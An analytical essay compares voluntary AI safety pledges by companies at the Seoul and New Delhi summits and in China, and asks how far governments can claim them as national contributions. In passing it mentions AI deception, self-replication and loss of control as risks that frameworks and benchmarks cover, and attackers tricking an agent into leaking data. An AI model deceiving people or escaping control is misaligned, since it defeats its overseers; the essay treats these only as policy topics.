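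By May 2024 Britain and South Korea had a single text for companies to sign, the Seoul Commitments. Each signatory had to produce a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it manages severe risks, beginning with risk assessment. Under the text the two governments announced, companies will assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

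Each company then sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. It can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below that level. If no safeguard can do this, the company must keep its promise not to develop or deploy the model.

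Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and its tests suggest that a new model could do this. The company adds filters that block such requests, tests the model again, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases it. The company has kept its promise, and it chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the filters without needing anyone else's agreement.

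A careless company could easily keep the promise by choosing thresholds that its models are unlikely to reach. Publication is the main protection against this, since it at least lets outsiders see the thresholds. But a company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It must also explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, but it does not have to involve any.

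The definition of frontier AI narrows the promise further. It covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a company whose best model trails the leaders has promised nothing about that model. Some of the sixteen signatories were probably in that position when they signed.

In the same document, the companies affirmed that they would implement eight "current best practices". These match the eight White House commitments in the same order. Nine of the sixteen signatories had already made those commitments in 2023. British officials acknowledged in their press release that the Seoul text built on the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code. The hosts' main additions were the promises about thresholds and seven signatories that had not made the White House commitments: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung,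 the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

### Two lists of companies

On the second day of the summit, South Korea announced another company text, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The table sorts the signatories of both texts by headquarters country.

| Country | Seoul Commitments, 21 May 2024 | Added to the Seoul Commitments, 7 February 2025 | Seoul AI Business Pledge, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
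| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | Adobe, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce (and Cisco from August 2024) |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None | Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None |
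| Canada | Cohere | None | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI | None | None |

Britain has no row of its own. The British government's press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind", where the commitments list only "Google". DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, so under the text's definition its home government is that of the United States. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government rather than an ordinary company, which makes its signature harder to separate from the state than Amazon's or Mistral's.

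The British government added the four later names three days before the Paris summit. The change note on the UK and Republic of Korea governments' official page for the commitments mentions only "additional organisations". MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them and pointed out that Zhipu had been the only Chinese company on the original list. The British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's request for comment. By then, a Labour government had replaced the Conservative one that had announced the original list as a summit host. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research non-profit METR later counted twelve companies that had published such policies.

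The Business Pledge was more South Korea's than Britain's. Science Minister Lee Jong-ho announced it with company representatives at the AI Global Forum in Seoul, according to the Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*. The Korea Times (2024) describes the forum as a side event of the summit and names all fourteen companies. Six of the fourteen were Korean, and eight had signed the Seoul Commitments the day before. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo opened the forum with a commercial argument for safety, calling it "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market".

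The Business Pledge covers many more subjects than the Seoul Commitments but requires less on each. In the full text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), the companies commit to safety research, internal risk management and work on watermarking "where appropriate". They also commit to keep investing in AI, work with small companies, train professionals and launch services for socially vulnerable people. They set no thresholds of intolerable risk, make no promise to hold back a dangerous model and give no deadline. The companies say they will work in line with the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments, but this general statement of support doesn't add their names to either text.

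Newspaper readers could easily have confused the two pledges. The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge responsible tech development* (2024) reported on 22 May that more than a dozen leading companies had pledged at a global summit to develop AI safely and "minimize risks". With a different number of companies, that description would also have fit the Seoul Commitments, signed a day earlier, but only the companies that signed those commitments had promised to stop if they could not reduce the risks.

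### What the governments signed, and how the hosts described it

Governments adopted their own texts at Seoul. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and said they would strive to promote cooperation on safety research. They recognised that frontier AI developers have a particular responsibility and noted the Seoul Commitments in that context, but a government takes on no obligation by noting or welcoming a company text.

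The ministers' statement of 22 May also covered thresholds. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union aimed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, with proposals ready before the Paris summit. They would try to identify when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, for example by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. The companies had the same deadline, February 2025, for publishing their own thresholds, but a missed deadline would be clearer in their case because the governments had only stated an aim.

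British ministers credited the company signatures to British leadership. In the UK government's release, Sunak called them a world first and said they "ensure" that leading companies will be transparent and accountable about their plans. "Ensure" is too strong a word for a voluntary text that neither host could enforce. Donelan said Britain was "leading the charge" on AI risks and that she was continuing to galvanise other nations. The ministry told Computer Weekly that the commitments were "a historic first".

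Lee was more restrained in the same release. He said that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone, and he welcomed the commitments that companies had established "in collaboration with" the two governments. He expected the companies to carry them out and hoped they would work with the AI safety institute. The release was a British document, so his words may not reflect how his government described the result to Koreans. At home, it could also point to the Business Pledge, which had three times as many Korean signatories.

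Despite these differences of tone, the two governments made the same commitments at Seoul. Both joined the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement, as did countries that had not hosted a summit, and neither accepted an extra duty to follow up on the signatures it had gathered. As the home government of Naver and Samsung, South Korea could at least expect those companies to tell it about their thresholds, but Britain had no such claim on any signatory.

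### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was much larger. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries, and note that it was the first in the series held in the Global South. Its subject was also different, as the organisers wanted to discuss how countries could use AI in farming, health, education and public services. At the opening ceremony on 19 February, the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies that backed them.

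The consultancy The Asia Group names eleven of the thirteen in *The Big Picture*. Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and all seven had signed the Seoul Commitments. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. None of the eleven comes from China or from a developing country other than India.

The companies made two promises. The first, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, is to publish findings before the next AI summit from anonymised and aggregated data on how people use their systems, either directly or by contributing to international efforts. Switzerland is due to host that summit in Geneva in 2027. The Indian ministry wants governments to use this evidence when they make policy on jobs and skills, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and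 good' endorsed at global summit*.

The second promise is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings, especially those that developers have neglected. Its wording is looser. The companies "aspire" to improve performance for users across the globe, will evaluate "a subset" of languages and remain free to choose the tools, benchmarks and systems. A company could test one model in two extra languages and reasonably claim to have complied. The promise about statistics is easier to check, because a company either will have published figures by the Geneva summit or will not.

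Vaishnaw called the commitments a "significant outcome" of the summit, as the Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reports. He also told the audience that the initiative put India "at the forefront of building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance". India chose the subjects, and speakers of languages that developers have neglected stand to gain from the second promise. But most of the companies that could supply the usage data or improve the leading models are American. The minister could fairly claim that India had persuaded the companies to put its concerns in writing.

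At least one newspaper confused the companies with the states. The Statesman's *'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reported that "participating nations" had agreed to the commitments, though no government had. The mistake is understandable, because a minister presented the company text, which had "commitments" in its title, on a stage with world leaders in attendance, and the summit was about to produce a document that governments did endorse.

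That document, the New Delhi declaration, appeared two days later. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it. More countries apparently joined afterwards. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. In April, Singh and colleagues reported 92 countries and the same two organisations.

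Unlike the leaders at Seoul, the governments at New Delhi did not mention the company commitments. They came closest when they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. They took note of several projects, such as a collection of successful AI uses that other countries could copy, and described them as voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. At the summit, India set a goal of having 100,000 graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) in its national computing programme by the end of 2026, but this was a plan for its own industry that other states could not rely on.

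Indian officials still described the outcome as support for India's own ideas. *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), a release from NeGD, the government's e-governance agency, claims a "Strong Global Endorsement of India's Responsible AI Vision" in its headline. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that "the world adopted" the declaration. On the same page, it celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who had taken a Responsible AI Pledge within 24 hours. By then India had gathered voluntary promises from companies and the public, and it presented both as national achievements.

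### From risk thresholds to adoption

The governments' vocabulary changed between Seoul and New Delhi, as did the companies' promises. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. A working group preparing for the New Delhi summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with a very similar purpose, which is probably the same project renamed.

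Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regards the change as a loss. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), he said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful in the same article. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and wanted them to lead to binding international agreements, though he did not claim that the New Delhi promises themselves reduced any serious risk.

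Singh and colleagues argue that the pressing questions for most countries are who controls the computing power, whether AI works in local languages and how it reaches people outside the big cities. In their view, the earlier summits mostly served the few countries that build frontier models. Testing in neglected languages could also help with safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language its developer hardly tested. However, the New Delhi text, where the companies wrote about performance and the quality of users' experience, does not ask them to look for such failures.

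Both readings have some support. Nobody cancelled the Seoul Commitments, and a company that signed both texts is still committed to what it promised in 2024. India also added subjects that the earlier hosts had neglected. But a host has only one summit at which to ask the leading companies for something new, and India did not ask them to tighten or report on their thresholds. Many of the same companies agreed both when Britain asked for safety policies and when India asked for help with adoption, which suggests that the host has considerable influence over what such a pledge contains. It probably also matters that neither request demanded much of the companies.

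The drafters may also have left out the word "safety" for diplomatic reasons. The United States and Britain had both declined to sign the Paris statement, and both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, so a text that avoided the subject would have been easier for Washington to accept. This explanation fits Britain less well, because Britain had complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security, and the New Delhi declaration has only a few general phrases on security. The pattern of endorsements can't establish why the drafters left the word out.

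### Whose contribution was Zhipu's signature?

South Korea could claim Samsung's signature in Seoul either as a host of the summit or as the company's home country. Zhipu's signature is harder to assign to one country, because Britain and South Korea gathered it but the company has its headquarters in China and, according to MLex, backing from Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi.

British officials mentioned Zhipu near the top of their release and stressed that the signatories came from both of the world's leading AI powers. Nine American companies were on the list, so adding a Chinese company made the text look more global than adding another American one could have. Britain and South Korea could accurately say that they had persuaded a Chinese developer to make the same promise as its American competitors.

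China's government hardly appeared in any of this. It had endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but it joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement at Seoul. The British release quotes representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories, two Chinese academics and the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, but no Chinese official. Zhipu's chief executive spoke in it about aligning AI with human values and did not mention any government. Officials in Beijing may have privately approved Zhipu's signature, but that would not make it a Chinese national contribution unless Beijing also presented it abroad.

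The commitments nevertheless give China a larger practical role than Britain or South Korea. Under the clauses on home governments, Zhipu should consult the Chinese government about its thresholds and share unpublished details with it. The company could also treat the hosts as "trusted actors", but it is not obliged to. Its thresholds should also align with international agreements that China has joined. If the countries behind the ministers' statement had later agreed shared thresholds without China, the text would not have required Zhipu to adopt them.

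If Zhipu then released a model that exceeded its own published threshold, Britain could protest or remove the company's name from a web page. China could act under its domestic law, but it had not promised at Seoul to do so. Other states would have no claim against Britain, South Korea or China. The promise was therefore Zhipu's own, and Britain and South Korea could at most present the work of obtaining it as their contribution. By the time MiniMax and 01.ai joined the list in February 2025, seventeen Chinese companies had signed the AIIA Commitments at home, and China had signatures of its own to present.

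## Speaking for a national industry: China in Paris and Shanghai

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA Commitments at home. A network of Chinese research institutions then made its public debut at the Paris summit, and in July 2025 it reissued the text in Shanghai, in Chinese and English, adding a seventh commitment and putting "China" at the front of the title. No ministry signed the pledge, but organisations close to the state wrote it, published it and told foreigners about it, so the companies' promise is hard to separate from the country's contribution.

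### Who wrote the pledge

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees much of the country's technology sector. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, advises on policy, helps write technical standards and tests AI models. CAICT also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium that works under the ministry's guidance. Yu Xiaohui is both the head of CAICT and the alliance's secretary-general.

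Unlike the White House commitments, the Chinese pledge has a known drafter, the think tank CAICT. In its AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), released in January 2026, CAICT states that it researched, drafted and published the commitments through the alliance. The companies therefore signed a text from an arm of the ministry that oversees them.

Singer (2025), of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. Singer also cites a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when CAICT officials led working groups in the alliance that produced recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge. These became a basis for Chinese regulations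 on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in December 2024 could reasonably expect some of its commitments to become legal requirements.

Even so, the text contains no commitment by the ministry or any other part of the state, only promises by the companies about their own models and data. CAICT's role in drafting the text also falls well short of the direction or control that would make the state responsible under international law for what a company later did with a model.

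### What the seventeen companies signed

An unofficial English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories under their registered names, which makes some familiar companies hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything. Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The other signatories are Alibaba, its affiliate Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

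Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul Commitments, while the other fourteen have signed only the Chinese text. According to Singer, the people behind the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before that summit, so the small number of Chinese signatories doesn't necessarily mean that the companies weren't interested.

The table sets the six Chinese commitments beside the nearest promises from Seoul.

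| AIIA Commitments (December 2024) | Nearest promise in the Seoul Commitments | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a safety leader and specialist teams; set risk baselines; manage risks throughout development and deployment; take safety measures for open-source projects | Assign responsibility inside the company; assess risks over a model's life; set thresholds for intolerable risk | A Seoul threshold can oblige a company to stop, while a Chinese baseline has no stated consequence; the Chinese text has a line on open source |
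| 2. Red-team models before release or update; for large models, test reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | Red-team for severe threats; assess risks before deployment | The Chinese text stresses reliability at work rather than extreme misuse |
| 3. Protect training data from poisoning; encrypt business data; stop models from leaking private information | Protect unreleased model weights | The Chinese text covers data but does not mention weights |
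| 4. Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity and guard against insiders | The Chinese text is more detailed on infrastructure |
| 5. Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limits and risks | Report publicly on capabilities, limits and suitable uses; share further details with trusted actors, including the home government | Close match, but without the clause on governments |
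| 6. Research frontier safety, including bias and uncontrollable behaviour in AI agents and robots; publish findings; build AI that helps with social problems | Research societal risks; build AI that helps with global problems | Close match; the Chinese text is more specific about agents |

Singer finds identical language in places and believes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The dates make this likely. But the two texts are most alike on testing, public reporting and research, where the Seoul hosts had drawn on the White House commitments. A drafter at CAICT could have found much the same ideas in the White House text or the Hiroshima Code. The Chinese companies made no promise like the Seoul signatories' undertaking to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

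Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive because Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them. Singer infers this from economic policy rather than from any record of the drafting, though it fits a text in which companies promise to test their models in finance and healthcare.

The Chinese companies also made no promise to label AI-generated content, which both the White House and Seoul texts include. This gap matters less, because a voluntary promise would have added little for companies operating in China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's regulation on deepfakes already required conspicuous labels. CAICT likewise treats labelling as a matter of legal compliance, along with the safety assessment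 and registration that generative AI services need before launch.

### A debut in Paris

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 as President Xi Jinping's special envoy. China signed the summit declaration, unlike the United States and Britain. Despite Zhang's rank, the government delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events.

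Chinese companies also made promises in Paris, but through other countries' projects, such as the Seoul list. Baidu, Lenovo and 35 other technology companies became founding members of a sustainable AI alliance that France had launched.

The new Chinese institution in Paris was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Five days before its launch event, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed the eight member institutions that it had found on the association's website:

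- Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- CAICT
- China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under MIIT
- Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

None of the companies that signed the AIIA Commitments is a member.

CnAISDA held an official side event on 11 February. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that more than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, chaired the event. He presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with such institutes abroad.

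Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, mentioned the company pledge in a speech. He first listed government documents, including the 2017 national AI development plan and a 2024 guide to AI standards. He then said that industry had responded on its own initiative, and gave three examples: the AIIA Commitments, a report on risk governance, and a safety benchmark for large models. The institute's account does not mention signatories or describe anyone handing out the text or asking other governments to take note of it.

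CnAISDA did share a document of its own at the event. Singer and colleagues reprint an excerpt with six proposals for international cooperation, on subjects such as terrorist misuse of AI and help for developing countries. The excerpt lists companies among several groups that should cooperate, but it does not mention the AIIA Commitments. The best-supported conclusion is that a state think tank cited the pledge in Paris as an example of what Chinese industry was doing. There is no sign that the Chinese government presented it to the summit the way Britain and South Korea had presented their list in Seoul.

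The association's proposals also went further than the companies' promises. CnAISDA wanted scientists and governments to agree on early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. Two months earlier, each company had promised only to set its own baselines, with no stated consequence for exceeding them.

### The pledge becomes Chinese

WAIC gave the association a much larger audience in July 2025. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, reports that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and that officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations attended a ministerial meeting. The organisers issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in the conference's name, with thirteen proposals that included shared platforms for safety testing. Concordia AI could not tell which part of the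 government, if any, would carry out the plan.

Much of what China launched in Shanghai was offered to other countries. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), a new governance centre would draw on China's practical experience to provide "international public goods".

CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary session on safety, where Yu Xiaohui and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reprinted CAICT's announcement with the full text in both languages.

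The first five commitments are almost the same as in December. In the sixth, the drafters replaced the passage on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots with a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI thinks the new version puts slightly more weight on frontier safety but points out that it does not define the risks. The change also moves the clause away from loss of control and towards misuse, which matches Yu's warning at the session that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the deleted passage contained the only words in the pledge that came near loss of control, a danger that Zheng Nanning raised at the same conference. Zheng, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could exceed "the boundaries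 of human forecasts and control".

The seventh commitment is new, and a company could satisfy most of it by sending people to conferences. It covers taking part in international dialogues on AI safety, sharing experience of managing risks, and providing education and training to narrow the global gap in AI.

The drafters still set no thresholds, although CnAISDA had called for them in Paris. The Shanghai laboratory published some at the time of the conference, in a risk management framework written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory assessed eighteen models against the indicators. The framework is a guideline and does not commit any developer to follow it.

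The companies themselves launched the commitments in December, but in July "members of China AI Safety and Development Association" did so, and the July text lists no companies. Most of the promises still concern what companies do, such as setting up safety teams "within the enterprise" and encrypting customers' data. Tsinghua University, for example, cannot appoint a safety leader at Tencent. For those promises, the Framework can only be a model text for companies or a statement about them by other institutions. CAICT says these institutions speak for "Chinese industry's" determination to work with the world.

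The Chinese and English versions also differ slightly. The Chinese text calls self-discipline key to winning the trust of society and accepts supervision by "all sectors of society". The English text expresses the hope of winning "the trust of the international community". The translator may simply have been following the English version of the December pledge, which has "the global community" in the same place. Whatever the reason, what is a promise to the public in Chinese seems to be addressed to foreign readers in English.

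CAICT described the result as a national achievement. It wrote in its announcement that China had actively encouraged leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and that foreign colleagues at the conference, whom it did not name, had highly praised the results. It also promised to contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" to the global governance of AI safety. CAICT was crediting China with getting companies to make promises, much as American and British officials said they had "secured" commitments from theirs. Of all the statements about the Chinese pledge, this one comes closest to presenting it as a national contribution. But it came from a think tank under a ministry, at a conference in China, and it did not commit the state to anything.

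In its January 2026 report, CAICT presented the Chinese pledge and the Seoul Commitments as comparable projects. It counted 22 companies that had signed the Chinese pledge and 20 that had signed the Seoul Commitments. It attributed the Seoul text to Britain's AI safety institute without mentioning South Korea, and said the signatories had promised to complete specified tests before release. The passage omitted their promise to hold back models they could not make safe enough.

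### Did DeepSeek withdraw?

DeepSeek was the most closely watched signatory. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a guest commentary, said that some important companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If this meant DeepSeek had withdrawn, it would seriously weaken the pledge, because DeepSeek was by then China's best-known AI developer. The opposing argument is that the second round was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, which no company could have signed yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round.

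CAICT's own material contradicts parts of both accounts. DeepSeek's name is missing from the July Framework, as are Alibaba's, Tencent's and every other company's, because the Framework lists no company signatories. Its absence is therefore not evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

The Framework contains seven commitments, which it calls a code of conduct, and most of them repeat the December text. It is not a work plan either. CAICT gave its plan in the accompanying announcement, where it said it would next work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing, presumably meaning the companies that had signed the earlier text.

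DeepSeek probably did not withdraw from the December pledge, judging by the number of signatories. Concordia AI reported in July 2025 that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) had joined the original seventeen, bringing the total to 22. CAICT gave the same total six months later. If DeepSeek had left, the total would have fallen to 21 unless another company had replaced it. If "second round" means these five newcomers, DeepSeek could not have been among them, since it had already signed.

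The claim about disclosure is only partly confirmed. CAICT reports that eighteen companies disclosed their practices in July 2025, seven months after the first signatures. At least four of the 22 signatories therefore did not, and the total alone does not show whether DeepSeek did. According to Concordia AI, the website that CAICT and the alliance set up summarised 43 common practices but gave little insight into any one company's practices.

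There is thus no good evidence that DeepSeek withdrew. Nor does a summary of common practices show that it kept its promises.

### Tests and a pledge on agents

The testing that CAICT promised in Shanghai builds on a safety benchmark it has run with the alliance since April 2024. ChinAI, an American newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarises a July 2025 round in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT assessed fifteen models from three signatories of the pledge: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It placed one in its safest category, three at low risk, nine at medium risk and two at high risk.

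Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so a foreign government usually can't link a bad score to a company that has promised to test its models. The tests also measure how models behave, while much of the pledge is about how companies organise themselves. A model could pass even if its developer had no safety leader and no plan for incidents.

CAICT has since widened the benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The drafters had removed this subject from the pledge seven months earlier. However, the tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new list. Companies can register to have their models assessed in June and July, and CAICT is then to issue certificates and publicise the results.

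In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, again under the alliance's leadership. Since agents can send messages or run programs, a mistake or a hidden instruction on a web page can do more harm than a bad answer from a chatbot. The drafters had removed agents from the general pledge in July 2025. It is unclear whether they were already planning a separate text.

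The pledge was well timed, because an agent called OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China. On 5 February, MIIT warned about certain versions of it through a vulnerability database. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could trick the agent into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it, known as the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests. Concordia AI stresses that the alliance had been working on agents before OpenClaw became popular, so the pledge was not simply a reaction to it.

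The companies signed the agent commitments about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Concordia AI joined panel discussions there, but its newsletter treats the commitments purely as domestic governance and does not connect them with the summit. The pledge therefore looks like a measure for the home market, unlike the July 2025 Framework, which has an English text and promises international dialogue.

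### In whose name CnAISDA speaks

CnAISDA describes its role in national terms. Before the Paris summit, its website referred to "representing China" in dialogue with foreign institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became its main public advocate, wrote at the launch that CnAISDA had government support. In Shanghai, Huo Fupeng said several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and Concordia AI considers his statement the first public confirmation of government support by an official.

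The AI Frontiers commentary found, however, that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. Its address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, say the association was created mainly on the initiative of experts. Fu, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao had worked for years to get severe AI risks onto the agenda at international meetings and in China. After Britain and the United States announced safety institutes in November 2023, Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and by late 2024 rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. A coalition of existing institutions let the government back the idea without choosing between them. On this account, the experts were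 sincerely concerned about AI. Yao told WAIC in 2024 that if people did nothing about it, "we are going to be eliminated".

A less generous view is that CnAISDA exists to occupy China's seat at international meetings. DigiChina notes that China was not a member of the international network of safety institutes that ten governments formed in San Francisco in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the sessions. It could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or Beijing had been slow to choose an institution. Either way, CnAISDA gave China an institution to send. Geopolitechs called the association a loose network without a secretariat, and doubted that a list of famous institutions would achieve much without an agenda, authority and resources.

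Singer and colleagues agree with the sceptics that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and that it has no substantial role in testing models at home. They also think the government backed it mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions. They differ from the sceptics on the founders' motives and on what the founders may achieve. They named WAIC 2025 as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. The Framework followed, and it went no further on thresholds than the companies had in December.

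The experts have gained some influence in China since then, but through other bodies. In March 2026, TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, set up a working group on the subject. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, leads the group, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of his deputies. CnAISDA's website lists both men among the association's leaders. This supports Singer and colleagues' prediction that the association would matter mainly through the standing it gave its members. A national standard on agents would probably affect Chinese developers more than anything CnAISDA has published.

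The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the association wants to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. DigiChina notes that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which is why the Framework has both words in its English title.

CnAISDA can therefore speak for China in discussions, with the government's knowledge and approval, but it has not shown that it can make promises for the state. Fu holds no ministerial office, and Huo confirmed only that the government had supported the association's creation. A foreign institute could agree on a testing method with CnAISDA's experts and use it with the members' laboratories, but it could not hold the Chinese government or DeepSeek to that agreement.

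### An organisation that states join

China's other institutional proposal from Shanghai went through ordinary diplomacy. In his speech at WAIC 2025, Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization. At the ministerial meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it. The plan had no timetable yet, and Shanghai was only the tentative headquarters. In July 2026, 29 states signed the organisation's founding agreement.

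Here the premier and a vice foreign minister spoke for the state, and governments signed in their own names. Such an agreement can create obligations between states once it is in force for them, though a signature alone may not be enough if a country must also ratify. No company needs to sign it, whereas companies signed the AIIA Commitments and no government did.

However, the organisation does not turn the companies' promises into state commitments. China announced three aims for it in 2025: cooperation on innovation, inclusive development to narrow the AI divide, and coordinated governance to keep AI beneficial. Only the third could easily extend to how companies test their models, and it is so broad that regular meetings would satisfy it. China has therefore put its companies' safety promises and its most formal offer to other states in separate institutions. The research network that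 speaks about the promises cannot bind the government. Governments can join the organisation, but its announced aims do not mention the promises.

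## What a state gains by offering company pledges

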